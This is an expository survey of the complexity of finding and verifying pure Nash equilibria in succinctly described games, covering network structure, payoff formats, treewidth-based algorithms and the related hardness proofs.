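Mixed equilibria of these games are trivial to find. If everyone plays 1 with probability $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, the probability that both of a player's neighbours play 1 is ½, so both actions have an expected payoff of ½ and nobody can gain by changing. This works for every circuit, including those that are never true. Brandt and colleagues show more generally that when all players have the same payoff function, there is a mixed equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, and it can be computed in polynomial time if there aren't too many actions. For these games, finding a mixed equilibrium is easier than deciding whether a pure one exists, unless P equals NP.

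Self-symmetric games are the only ones of the four where Brandt and colleagues found large easy cases. Suppose each player makes one of two complementary goods, and gets 1 if the player and their neighbours together make both goods, and 0 if they all make the same one. In an equilibrium, every player must have a neighbour who makes the other good. A path that starts at any player and keeps moving to such a neighbour alternates between the goods and eventually returns to a player it has already visited, which closes a cycle of even length. Conversely, if every player can reach an even cycle by moving from neighbour to neighbour, one can alternate the goods around such cycles and then have each remaining player make the good that a neighbour with an assigned good does not. So a pure equilibrium exists exactly when every player can reach an even cycle.

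This condition can fail. Suppose seven producers sit at a round table, and each one's neighbours are the next person clockwise and the third person clockwise. All cycles in this network are odd, so there is no pure equilibrium. (Brandt and colleagues obtain a seven-player example from the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines, and mention that every smaller game of this type has a pure equilibrium.) For many years, nobody knew whether even cycles could be detected in polynomial time in a network whose links have a direction, but there is now an algorithm. For self-symmetric games with two payoff values and at most three neighbours per player, we can always decide in polynomial time whether a pure equilibrium exists. Most of these games either reduce to detecting even cycles or have an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same action. The exception is a game with three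 neighbours per player, in which players get a payoff of 1 if an odd number of people among themselves and their neighbours play action 1, and 0 otherwise. Any player can turn an even number into an odd one by switching, so in an equilibrium all these numbers must be odd. That condition is a system of linear equations modulo 2, which can be solved in polynomial time. With four neighbours, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium becomes NP-complete.

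### Pareto and strong equilibria

In FRIENDS, two of the four pure equilibria give every player a payoff of 2, and the other two give every player 1. Gottlob and colleagues call a pure equilibrium a *Pareto equilibrium* if no other pure equilibrium is better for every player, so only the first two are Pareto equilibria.

Every game with a pure equilibrium has a Pareto equilibrium. Since there are finitely many pure equilibria, at least one has the highest total payoff, and no other can be better for every player. A Pareto equilibrium therefore exists exactly when a pure equilibrium does, so deciding whether one exists is just as hard.

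Recognising a Pareto equilibrium, however, is harder than recognising a pure one. We can give a short proof that a profile is not a Pareto equilibrium by pointing to a player who can gain by deviating or to another equilibrium that everyone prefers, but there may be no short proof that a profile is one. The problem is co-NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Checking whether a profile is a strong equilibrium is also co-NP-complete, and there the short proof of a "no" is a group of players and a joint change that benefits all of them.

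| | Does one exist? | Is this profile one? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | NP-complete | in P |
| Pareto equilibrium | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Strong equilibrium | complete for the second level | co-NP-complete |

These results are for games in graphical normal form, and the hardness results hold even when each player has at most three neighbours. Strong equilibria are harder in the first column because a game can have pure equilibria without having a strong one. One has to find a candidate and check that no coalition would gain by deviating from it.

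To prove that this is harder, Gottlob and colleagues use formulas with two sets of variables, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and ask whether one can choose the $\alpha$s so that the formula is true for all values of the $\beta$s. This is a standard complete problem for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For the formula "$\alpha$ or $\beta$", the answer is yes, since one can make $\alpha$ true. For "$\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same value", the answer is no, because $\beta$ can always differ from $\alpha$.

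The corresponding game has a player for each variable and a network of evaluators who work out whether the formula is true. In every pure equilibrium the formula is true and everyone gets 1. The $\alpha$ players get 1 whatever happens, so they can never gain by joining a coalition. The $\beta$ players and the evaluators get 2 if the $\beta$ players make the formula false while the evaluators all switch to a special action, w. In the second example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both true, $\beta$ can switch to false while the evaluators switch to w, and all of them gain. In the first example, if $\alpha$ is true, $\beta$ can't make the formula false, so no coalition gains and the equilibrium is strong.

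The outcome after such a switch must not itself be an equilibrium. To ensure this, the construction adds a player, the duplicator, who tries to copy the evaluator at the top of the network. When the others play w, that evaluator gains by choosing something different from the duplicator, so one of the two always gains by switching, as in matching pennies.

### Only avoiding the worst action

A pure equilibrium requires every player to choose a best reply. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, ask whether the problem gets easier if players only have to avoid their *worst reply*, an action that gives a strictly lower payoff than every other action. This changes nothing for a player with two actions, since avoiding the worse one means choosing the better one, but it rules out at most one action for a player with 100.

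They prove that for any fixed number of actions $m\ge2$, it is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit game has a profile in which nobody plays a worst reply. The proof replaces each input of a Boolean circuit with a group of $m$ players, numbered 1 to $m$, who each choose an action from $0,\dots,m-1$. Each player's payoff is the remainder when the player's number plus the sum of the group's actions is divided by $m$. For example, if $m=3$ and the group plays 0, 2 and 2, the sum is 4 and the payoffs are 2, 0 and 1. The second player gets 0 but would get 1 or 2 by switching actions, so this player's action is a worst reply. Every group always has a player in this position, because the $m$ payoffs are all different and one of them must be 0.

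A pure equilibrium is possible only when the players receive a bonus of $m+1$. Everyone receives it if the members of each group all choose 0 or all choose 1 and these values, used as inputs, make the circuit true. Any player who then deviates breaks their group's agreement and loses the bonus. The pure equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles in which no player gives a worst reply, and they exist only if some input makes the circuit true.

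Ahunbay and colleagues find the same equivalence in *potential games*, where a single function of the profile rises by exactly as much as a deviating player gains. These games always have a pure equilibrium, because any profile that maximizes the function is one. Finding a pure equilibrium and finding a profile without a worst reply are both complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution that no small change improves.

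The bonus in the NP-completeness proof depends on what everyone does, so these games have short descriptions as circuits but not as local tables. If players have few neighbours and many actions, the two problems come apart. Ahunbay and colleagues look at graphical games in which

$$m\ge e(\Delta^2+1),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours and $e\approx2.718$. This means at least 6 actions if players have one neighbour, 14 if they have up to two, and 28 if they have up to three. Every such game has a profile in which nobody plays a worst reply. To see why, let all players choose at random. Each has at most one worst reply, and so hits it with probability at most $1/m$. Whether this happens to a given player depends only on that player and the neighbours, so it is connected with the same event for at most $\Delta^2$ others. The Lovász Local Lemma, a standard tool of probability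 theory, guarantees that one can avoid all of a set of bad events if each has probability at most $p$, each depends on at most $d$ others, and $e\,p\,(d+1)\le1$. With $p=1/m$ and $d=\Delta^2$, that is the condition above. A randomised algorithm finds such a profile in polynomial time.

In the same class of games, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium is in P if $m\le27$ and NP-complete if $m\ge28$. With 27 or fewer actions, the inequality allows each player at most two neighbours, so the network consists of separate paths and cycles, where the problem is easy. With 28, it allows three neighbours, which is enough to prove NP-hardness using the game of variables and clauses, padded with copies of the three actions.

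The padded games also show that every profile can satisfy the weaker condition. With ten copies of t and nine each of f and u, for example, every action has the same payoff as its other copies, so none is strictly worst. Deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium is still as hard as before.

Another way to relax the problem is to constrain only some of the players. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the players must each choose one of the best fraction $\beta$ of their actions. If $\alpha\le\beta$, drawing a few random profiles is enough, because each player succeeds with probability at least $\beta$, and so on average at least a fraction $\beta$ of them succeed. If $\alpha>\beta$, Ahunbay and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for circuit games. With ten actions per player, it is therefore easy to find a profile in which 90% of players avoid their worst reply, but NP-hard to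 find one in which 91% do. If players must choose a best reply instead, the threshold is 10%.

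## Why does a simple network not help when utilities are programs?

The hardness proofs for local tables spread a formula or circuit over many players because a small table can't hold all of it, and the connections between those players form cycles. If programs compute the payoffs (or *utilities*), one player's payoff can depend on a whole formula, so the network can be much simpler. Gottlob and colleagues proved that for games in general form, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if the dependency graph has no cycles and every player has only two actions.

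### A formula inside one payoff

Their proof turns a formula into a game whose network is a star. Each variable becomes a leaf player, who chooses t or f and gets 1 whatever happens. The player at the centre, T, chooses between s ("satisfied") and u ("unsatisfied"). T has one more neighbour, H, who chooses between g ("good") and b ("bad"). H's payoff depends only on T and H, while T's also depends on whether the leaves' choices make the formula true:

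| T and H play | T gets, if the formula is true | T gets, if the formula is false | H gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and g | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u and g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s and b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If some setting satisfies the formula, there is a pure equilibrium in which the leaves play that setting, T plays s and H plays g. Everyone then gets 1, the highest payoff in the game.

For the other direction, suppose the leaves' choices make the formula false. T and H are then playing matching pennies. If they play s and g, T gains by switching to u. H then gains by switching to b, T by switching back to s, and H by switching back to g, so none of the four combinations is an equilibrium. Therefore, if no choices make the formula true, the game has no pure equilibrium.

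When the formula is true, T always prefers s, and H then prefers g, so each satisfying setting corresponds to exactly one pure equilibrium. For example, the clauses "$X$ or $Y$" and "not $X$ or $Y$" give a star with two pure equilibria, in which $Y$ plays t and $X$ plays either action. If we add the clause "not $Y$", the star has no pure equilibrium.

The leaves' indifference can leave T and H switching forever. Suppose the formula has only the first two clauses, and $X$ and $Y$ both start at f. $Y$ could end the switching by playing t, but it gets 1 either way and so has no reason to move.

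A mixed equilibrium, however, is easy to find in these games. One can fix any setting for the leaves and evaluate the formula once. If the formula is true, T plays s and H plays g. If it is false, T and H each toss a fair coin.

### Moving the difficulty between payoffs and network

The UPC slides prove NP-completeness for general form with a similar game without T or H. The players are the variables, who all get 5 if the formula is true. If it is false, the first two play a game without a pure equilibrium, and the rest get 1. This proof works just as well when the network doesn't matter, but every player's payoff depends on the whole formula, so in general all the players are neighbours of one another. In Gottlob and colleagues' proof, the network is a star because the leaves have constant payoffs and only T's payoff depends on the formula.

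Schoenebeck and Vadhan do the opposite in their proof for games with small local tables, building the circuit into the network. They create a player for each gate, who gets 1 for computing that gate correctly and 0 otherwise. Two more players play matching pennies if the output gate plays "false". Each payoff depends on only a few players, but if an input feeds two gates whose outputs later combine, the connections form a cycle.

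The problem is therefore NP-complete both when players have few neighbours but the network is complicated, and when the network is simple but one player has many neighbours. The star needs a centre with a neighbour for every variable. If players had few enough neighbours, a computer could convert the programs into local tables, and the problem would then be easy on a network without cycles.

Strong equilibria don't become easier on a star either. Gottlob and colleagues divide the leaves into $\alpha$ and $\beta$ players and change two payoffs. The $\beta$ players get 2 if T plays u and 1 if T plays s. T gets 2 instead of 1 for playing u when the formula is false and H plays g.

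In a pure equilibrium everyone gets 1, and a group can gain only if its $\beta$ players make the formula false while T switches to u. T replaces the network of evaluators used in the version with local tables. A strong equilibrium again exists exactly when the $\alpha$ players can make the formula true whatever the $\beta$ players do. Deciding whether one exists is therefore complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is for unrestricted networks.

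### The same star as a table

Suppose the formula has 100 variables and 400 clauses of three variables each. Eight bits are enough to identify a variable and whether it is negated, so the formula fits into 9,600 bits, and T's payoff program needs little else. In graphical normal form, each leaf's table has only two entries and H's has four. But T has 101 neighbours, so T's table has $2^{102}$ entries, about $5\times10^{30}$.

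With this table as input, the problem is in P. All the other players are T's neighbours, so each profile has its own cell in T's table, and a computer can test every profile in polynomial time, as in standard normal form. The same is true of any star in graphical normal form.

The players, payoffs, equilibria and search are the same as before. Testing all $2^{100}$ settings of the leaves takes time exponential in the size of a 9,600-bit formula, but not in the size of a table of $5\times10^{30}$ numbers.

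The polynomial algorithm therefore doesn't help someone who has only the formula. They would first have to write down the table, which would take about 160 trillion years at a billion entries a second. To fill it in, they would have to evaluate the formula at every setting, so they would already know whether any setting makes it true.

A table can make a problem look easy even when it wastes no space. If T's payoffs follow no pattern, no program is much shorter than the table, and an algorithm may have to read most of the entries to find a setting that works, so polynomial time in the length of the table is a reasonable standard. That standard is misleading for the star because its table is so repetitive that a few pages can replace it.

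NP-completeness is a property of the problem over all inputs, so it doesn't show that any particular star is hard to solve. For any single game, a trivial program correctly prints whether it has a pure equilibrium. Large families of formulas are also easy. If every clause has at most two variables, for instance, a well-known algorithm finds a satisfying setting in polynomial time if there is one, and with it a pure equilibrium of the star.

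### Too many actions to list

General form still requires a list of every player's actions. Àlvarez, Gabarro and Serna asked in *Equilibria problems on games* (2011) how the difficulty of such problems depends on how concisely the game is described. The UPC slides, which draw on that paper, define a more concise format called *implicit form*. Each player's actions are all the strings of $m$ bits, so the description only has to specify $m$ instead of listing the actions. With $m=50$, each player has about $10^{15}$ actions. The circuit games of Schoenebeck and Vadhan also allow actions to be described this way, and the slides treat the two formats as equivalent.

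Comparing a player's current action with one alternative is still quick, since it takes only two runs of the payoff program. But a profile is an equilibrium only if no player has a better alternative, and there may now be too many alternatives to try.

Checking whether a proposed pure strategy profile is an equilibrium can be hard even with a single player. Given a formula with $n$ variables, let the player choose a string of $n+1$ bits. If the first bit is 0, the payoff is 0. If it is 1, the remaining bits are a setting of the variables, and the payoff is 1 if this setting satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Choosing all zeros is then an equilibrium exactly when no setting satisfies the formula, so checking is co-NP-hard. It is also in co-NP, and therefore co-NP-complete, because a better action for some player is a short proof that the profile is not an equilibrium.

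Schoenebeck and Vadhan use the same argument for circuit games and add that a tolerance below 1 doesn't help. If each player has only two actions, however, there is only one alternative per player to try, so the check is in P.

A pure equilibrium exists if there is a profile such that, for every player and every alternative action, the player does not gain by switching. There are now too many alternative actions to check one by one, which puts the problem of deciding whether such a profile exists in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The same problem for strong equilibria is at that level because many groups of players could deviate together, but here the number of actions available to a single player is enough.

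To show that the problem is complete for the second level, Schoenebeck and Vadhan need only two players. They start with a circuit $C$ that takes two strings, $x$ and $y$, and ask whether some $x$ makes $C$ output 1 for every $y$. Player 1 chooses an $x$ or passes, and player 2 chooses a $y$ or passes. Player 1's payoffs are as follows, and player 2 gets 1 minus that amount:

| | Player 2 chooses $y$ | Player 2 passes |
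|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses $x$ | $C(x,y)$ | 1 |
| Player 1 passes | 1 | 0 |

If some $x$ works for every $y$, player 1 can choose it and get 1. Player 2 then gets 0 whether it chooses a $y$ or passes, so this $x$ and any $y$ form an equilibrium.

If there is no such $x$, one player can always gain by switching, because one of them must be getting 0. If player 1 is getting 0, they can get 1 by passing when player 2 has chosen a string, or by choosing a string when player 2 has passed. If player 2 is getting 0 and player 1 has chosen an $x$, player 2 can gain by switching to a $y$ for which $C$ outputs 0. If player 1 has passed, player 2 can gain by passing too.

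The UPC slides use four players instead. The first two choose the values of the two groups of variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. Whenever the formula is false, the other two play a game with no pure equilibrium. The two-player version doesn't need this second pair because it includes the option of passing.

With two players, the network is a single line between them. The only simpler network has no lines, which leaves each player in a one-player game, and such a game always has a pure equilibrium, namely the action with the highest payoff. So if the actions are implicit, no restriction on the shape of the network makes the problem easier unless it forbids lines altogether.

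### Many players or many actions

The number of profiles doesn't explain the difference between NP and the second level. A game with 100 players and two actions each has $2^{100}$ profiles, and so does a game with two players and $2^{50}$ actions each. But to check a profile, one has to consider 100 alternatives in the first game and about $2\times10^{15}$ in the second. Alvarez, Gabarro and Serna (2005), in *Pure Nash equilibria in games with a large number of actions*, had already found this split. The existence problem is NP-complete with many players and a constant number of actions, and complete for the second level with a constant number of players and exponentially many actions. (If the number of players is constant and the description lists the actions, the problem is in P, because there are only polynomially many profiles.)

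A large number of actions doesn't always make deviations hard to check. In a congestion game on a road network, an action is a route, and the number of routes can be exponential in the number of roads. But a driver who knows how many others are using each road can find the best route with a shortest-path algorithm. These games also always have a pure equilibrium, so there is no need to decide whether one exists. The hardness proofs rely on payoffs that don't let a player find the best action this easily.

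But such payoffs can occur outside hardness proofs. Gabarró, García and Serna (2008) studied *angel-daemon games*, which assess how well a web or grid application copes with a limited number of failures. The angel chooses some of the failures to minimize the damage, and the daemon chooses others to maximize it. An action is a set of components that fail, so a player who chooses 10 components out of 50 has about ten billion actions. They showed that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is complete for the second level.

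### Input format against network

The following table shows how hard it is to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists. "Few neighbours" means few enough to convert the programs into local tables in polynomial time. LOGCFL is a class inside P whose problems can be solved quickly in parallel. The entry for implicit actions without cycles comes from the two-player game with passing.

| Form of the input | Any network | Network without cycles | Source |
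|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal form | logarithmic space | logarithmic space | Gottlob and colleagues |
| Graphical normal form | NP-complete | LOGCFL-complete, so in P | Gottlob and colleagues |
| General form, few neighbours | NP-complete | in P | Gottlob and colleagues |
| General form | NP-complete | NP-complete | Gottlob and colleagues |
| Implicit form or circuit game, exponentially many actions | complete for the second level | complete for the second level | Alvarez and colleagues for any network; Schoenebeck and Vadhan for both |

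## When can a pure equilibrium be found quickly?

A player's local table shows which combinations of actions leave that player with no reason to switch. Finding a pure equilibrium is hard because the tables overlap, so a choice that suits one player can give several others a reason to switch. If the overlaps form a tree, or something close to one, a computer can search quickly by handling a few of them at a time.

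Gottlob and colleagues make this precise by translating the game into a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints. Each constraint applies to a few variables and specifies which combinations of their values are allowed. A solution assigns every variable a value so that all the constraints hold.

In the translation, each player becomes a variable whose values are the player's actions. Each player also has one constraint, which covers the player and the neighbours and allows exactly those combinations in which the player's action is a best reply. The solutions are therefore the pure equilibria. In FRIENDS, for example, Frank's constraint allows six of the eight possible combinations:

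| Frank | Pauline | Robert |
|---|---|---|
| film | film | film |
| film | film | opera |
| opera | film | opera |
| film | opera | film |
| opera | opera | film |
| opera | opera | opera |

Pauline's constraint allows the two combinations in which she is with Frank, Robert's allows the two in which he is not with Frank, and Mary's allows the two in which she is with Robert. George's allows all eight, since he can't affect his own payoff. Each constraint now lists only the combinations in which that player is content, without the payoffs.

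### Working down a street

Suppose five people run cafés in a row, and each opens either in the morning (M) or in the evening (E). The owners at the two ends get a payoff of 1 for opening at the same time as their only neighbour, and 0 otherwise. The three in between get 1 for each neighbour who opens at the other time. So an owner at the end can't gain by switching if they open at the same time as their neighbour, and an owner in between can't gain by switching if at least one neighbour opens at the other time.

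An algorithm can start at one end and keep a list of choices for two adjacent owners. A pair stays on the list if the owners before the second one can all be content:

| Owners | Pairs on the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | MM, EE | owner 1 has to match owner 2 |
| 2 and 3 | ME, EM | owner 2 matches owner 1, so has to differ from owner 3 |
| 3 and 4 | MM, ME, EM, EE | owner 3 already differs from owner 2 |
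| 4 and 5 | MM, ME, EM, EE | owner 3 can open at a different time from owner 4 |

Finally, owner 5 has to match owner 4, which leaves MM and EE. A pure equilibrium therefore exists, and we can find it by working backwards. If owners 4 and 5 open in the morning, owner 4 is content only if owner 3 opens in the evening. Owner 2 must then open in the morning, and so must owner 1. The result is MMEMM, and the only other equilibrium is EEMEE, which swaps morning and evening.

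With three cafés, the list becomes empty, so there is no pure equilibrium. Owner 2 is content only if owner 3 chooses differently, but owner 3 is now at the end of the street and wants to match owner 2.

This method is called *dynamic programming*. It works because owner 1's choice no longer matters once the algorithm has listed the possible pairs for owners 2 and 3. With $m$ actions, each list has at most $m^2$ pairs, and each step tries at most $m^3$ combinations. For 100 cafés with two actions each, the algorithm makes at most 800 checks, compared with $2^{100}$ possible profiles.

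On a tree, the algorithm starts at the leaves and combines the lists where branches meet. Gottlob and colleagues use a *join tree*, whose nodes are constraints instead of players, with all the constraints that involve a given player connected. For FRIENDS, Frank's constraint can go at the top, with the other four directly below it.

On the way up, the algorithm deletes every row of Frank's table that conflicts with a constraint below it. Pauline's constraint removes the two rows in which she and Frank are apart. Robert's removes two more, in which he is with Frank. Two rows remain. In one, Frank and Pauline are at the film and Robert is at the opera; in the other, Frank and Pauline are at the opera and Robert is at the film. Mary's and George's constraints remove nothing. On the way down, each remaining row determines Mary's choice but allows either choice for George, which gives the four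 equilibria.

If there are several rows to choose from at the top, picking the one with the highest payoff for Frank leads to a Pareto equilibrium, because no other equilibrium is better for Frank and so none can be better for everybody. A game may have exponentially many equilibria, in which case no algorithm can list them all quickly. But this algorithm never has to undo a choice on its way down, so the time it takes to list them is polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list.

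Restricting the network to a tree helps less with strong equilibria. For games in graphical normal form on a tree, one can check in polynomial time whether a given profile is a strong equilibrium, but deciding whether one exists is still NP-complete. In Gottlob and colleagues' proof, the players at the leaves of a tree represent the clauses of a formula, and each picks a variable or negated variable that would make its clause true. If one picks $X$ and another picks "not $X$", the players on the path between them can form a coalition and all gain. None of these players could detect the contradiction alone, since the two clauses may be far apart.

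### Networks that are close to trees

*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. We put the players into bags, with each player allowed in several, and connect the bags to form a tree. Two players joined by a line must share at least one bag, and the bags containing any given player must form a connected part of the tree. The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any possible arrangement. *Pathwidth* is defined the same way, except that the bags must form a single row.

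Because the bags containing a player must be connected, an algorithm can discard information about that player once it has passed the last of those bags. For the street of cafés, the bags are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on, and the definition subtracts one from the size of the largest bag so that the treewidth here is 1. If the street closes into a ring, adding owner 1 to every bag gives a treewidth of 2. A square grid of 100 players has treewidth 10, and a network in which all $n$ players are connected to each other has treewidth $n-1$.

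FRIENDS has treewidth 2, because of the triangle between Frank, Pauline and George. Gottlob and colleagues also add Laura to the group, who would like to see the film with George, or the opera with Pauline and Mary. Adding her raises the treewidth to 3.

They prefer a more general measure, *hypertree width*. Suppose we draw a loop around each player and the player's neighbours. Hypertree width is based on the number of loops needed to cover a bag, whereas treewidth is based on the number of players in it. FRIENDS has hypertree width 1 despite its triangle, and adding Laura raises the width to 2. If everyone depends on everyone else, a single loop contains all the players, so the hypertree width is 1 even though the treewidth is $n-1$. Hypertree width is always at most the treewidth plus one, because the loops of the players in a bag together cover it.

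Counting loops makes sense for graphical normal form because the input already contains a table of all the combinations inside each loop. Covering a bag with two loops means combining two tables, and the size of the result is at most the square of the larger table's size. Gottlob and colleagues prove that for games in graphical normal form with a fixed bound on hypertree width or treewidth, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none, however large the neighbourhoods are.

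Finding an arrangement of bags with the smallest width is NP-hard in general, but for any fixed width, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an arrangement of that width if one exists.

### Programs also need small neighbourhoods

When payoffs are given as programs (general form), low treewidth does not guarantee that a pure equilibrium can be found quickly. The problem is already hard on a star whose centre player has a payoff that encodes a Boolean formula, and a star has treewidth 1. Before the dynamic programming can begin, the algorithm must write down each player's constraints, which requires running the payoff programs on every combination of the neighbours' actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

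If $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours and $m$ the largest number of actions, there are up to $m^\Delta$ such combinations. Gottlob and colleagues compare this number with the length of the game's description, $\|G\|$, by defining the *intricacy* of a game:

$$i(G)=\frac{\Delta\,\log m}{\log\|G\|}.$$

Rearranging gives $m^\Delta=\|G\|^{i(G)}$, so raising the description length to the power of the intricacy gives the number of combinations. A game with a 100,000-bit description, two actions and 16 neighbours has an intricacy of 0.96. For a star with 101 neighbours and a 10,000-bit description, the intricacy is 7.6, and it grows without limit as the formula gets more variables. A class of games has small neighbourhood if there is a constant $c$ such that every player has at most $c\log\|G\|/\log m$ neighbours, which is equivalent to no game in the class having an intricacy above $c$.

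Replacing several neighbours with one who has an action for each combination of theirs does not lower the intricacy. Suppose a player has ten neighbours with two actions each, and a single neighbour with 1,024 actions replaces them. There are still 1,024 combinations to go through, and the numerator of the intricacy is still 10, since $10\times\log_2 2$ and $1\times\log_2 1{,}024$ are both 10. The numerator is divided by $\log m$, so with a description of 100,000 bits, an intricacy of at most 1 allows 16 neighbours if players have two actions, but only one if they have 1,024.

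If both the intricacy $i(G)$ and the hypertree width $h$ are bounded, the problem is in P. The algorithm translates the game into a set of tree-shaped constraints of size $\|G\|^{O(i(G)\times h)}$ and solves them as before. The hardness proofs for three neighbours per player and for the star show that neither bound is enough alone. Gottlob and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume a fixed limit on neighbours or a network without cycles, but they expect many natural games to have both bounded intricacy and bounded hypertree width.

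### Using many processors

Gottlob and colleagues show that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is LOGCFL-complete for games in graphical normal form with bounded treewidth or hypertree width. LOGCFL contains the problems that one can translate, using only logarithmic space, into recognising a context-free language, such as the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets. A computer with polynomially many processors that can all read and write the same memory cells at once can solve any of these problems in time proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input.

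On the street of cafés, for example, many processors can work on short stretches at the same time instead of starting at one end. Each finds which choices at the two ends of its stretch allow everyone inside to be content. The processors then join adjacent stretches in pairs, so 100 cafés take about seven rounds. Most problems in P are not known to allow such a speed-up, because each step may depend on the result of the one before.

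Completeness means that every other problem in LOGCFL reduces to this one, even if the network is a tree. Searching a big table for an equilibrium takes only logarithmic space, but searching small tables on a tree can be done in logarithmic space only if every problem in LOGCFL can be.

### Equilibria as the most probable outcomes

In 2006, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou published another way to derive these algorithms, using methods from statistics. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* (Daskalakis, 2018), a version of the same work, turns the game into a *Markov random field*, a probability distribution that is a product of factors, each depending on only a few variables. Each player contributes a factor of 1 if the player's action is a best reply and $\varepsilon<1$ otherwise. A profile in which $k$ players are not playing a best reply therefore has weight $\varepsilon^k$,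 and its probability is proportional to that weight.

If all five friends see the film, only Robert would rather be elsewhere, so that profile has weight $\varepsilon$. The four equilibria each have weight 1. A game has a pure equilibrium exactly when its most probable profile has weight 1, and finding the most probable outcome is a standard task in statistics.

One can also set $\varepsilon=0$, so that only equilibria have weight. The weights of all profiles in which Frank sees the film then add up to 2, the number of equilibria in which he sees it. The *junction tree algorithm* computes such sums for small groups of players by passing tables from bag to bag. Used this way, it is equivalent to dynamic programming, and it only has to track whether each sum is zero.

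This approach led to a new class of easy games. Daskalakis points out that games of practical interest often have no fixed bound on their treewidth. He proves that if the numbers of neighbours and actions have fixed limits, the problem is still in P when the treewidth grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is now the number of players.

The limit on neighbours matters because an algorithm can check whether a player is content only if the player and all their neighbours are in the same bag. A simple way to ensure this is to take the bags of a tree decomposition of the original network and add the neighbours of every player in them. If the treewidth is $w$, the new bags contain at most $(w+1)(\Delta+1)$ players. With two actions, three neighbours and a treewidth of $\log_2 n$, a bag has up to $2^{4(\log_2 n+1)}=16n^4$ combinations of actions. This is polynomial in $n$, but for 1,000 players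 it is $1.6\times10^{13}$.

For networks with higher treewidth, Daskalakis suggests simulated annealing and other methods that move at random towards more probable profiles. These may find an equilibrium in practice, but they are not guaranteed to do so in polynomial time.

### Players who affect nobody

A pure equilibrium can be easy to find even when the network has large treewidth. Suppose the players form a large square grid, which has large treewidth, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of the neighbours above and to the left. A pure equilibrium always exists, and one can find it by starting in the top left corner and going row by row, giving each player a best reply to the choices already made.

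*Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games* (Jiang and Safari, 2010) generalises this idea. A player who affects nobody else's payoff can wait until the others have chosen and then pick a best reply, so removing this player does not change whether a pure equilibrium exists. This may leave another player who affects nobody, and we can remove that player too. The network that remains when we can remove no more players is the *reduced graph*. In FRIENDS, removing George and Mary leaves a path with Frank between Pauline and Robert. In the grid, we can remove every player.

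Jiang and Safari then ask which classes of networks are easy when the payoffs and the number of actions are unrestricted. They consider only networks with a fixed limit on how many neighbours' actions can affect a player, since local tables are otherwise impractically large. For classes of such networks, the problem is in P exactly when the reduced graphs have bounded treewidth.

The "only if" part rests on two assumptions. The first is a technical condition that a program can list the networks in the class. The second is the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], which concerns the problem of finding a *clique*, a set of $k$ points in a network that are all connected to one another. Trying every group of $k$ points takes about $n^k$ steps, where $n$ is the number of points. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can solve the problem in $F(k)\,n^c$ steps, where $F$ is any computable function and $c$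 is a constant that does not depend on $k$. Problems with such an algorithm are *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in FPT, and a problem is *W[1]-hard* if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for finding cliques.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 removed one reason to believe the conjecture. But the conjecture isn't known to imply the hypothesis, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses the conjecture to recover many results previously derived from the hypothesis. Jiang and Safari's result never depended on the hypothesis.

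Gottlob and colleagues could design a network to suit their formula, but Jiang and Safari's hardness proof has to work on any network with a large reduced graph, so they can choose only the payoffs. They start from constraint problems that Grohe had already shown to be hard and let the players choose values for the variables. A player always has a best reply, even when a constraint cannot be satisfied, so they give the players two extra "failure" actions. A player prefers a failure action if their constraint is violated or if a player who affects them fails. Failure spreads along the arrows until it reaches a cycle, which always exists because everyone in a reduced graph affects someone in it. On the cycle, one player wants to choose the opposite failure action from the player before, and the rest want to copy the player before them. This longer version of matching pennies has no pure equilibrium.

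The theorem shows that the result for treewidth of order $\log n$ depends on the limit on the number of actions. Without that limit, classes with treewidth of this order are hard unless removing players reduces the treewidth to a constant. The theorem also rules out finding further easy classes of this kind with width measures designed specifically for directed graphs.

More classes become easy if one also knows which players have the same payoff function. One of Jiang and Safari's examples has ten players on the left, ten on the right, and two more for each left-right pair, 220 in all. The players on the left all have the same payoff function, as do those on the right, and the two additional players play the same game for every pair. The treewidth is at least ten, but it is enough to look at one player from the left, one from the right and the two additional players for that pair. If these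 four have an equilibrium, everyone else can copy them, and if they have none, the whole game has none either.

### The flaw in a faster algorithm

Local tables of moderate size can still cause trouble. The natural dynamic programme stores the actions of all players in a bag and all their neighbours, so its running time grows like

$$m^{(\Delta+1)w}=\left(m^{\Delta+1}\right)^w.$$

The expression in brackets is the size of the largest local table. For any fixed treewidth $w$, the running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the input, but the degree of the polynomial increases with $w$. Thomas and van Leeuwen mistakenly claimed that an algorithm for networks that resemble trees needs only $m^w$ steps, times a fixed polynomial. Lampis and Lu write that this claim had been accepted as the best known result, and they explain where the error is.

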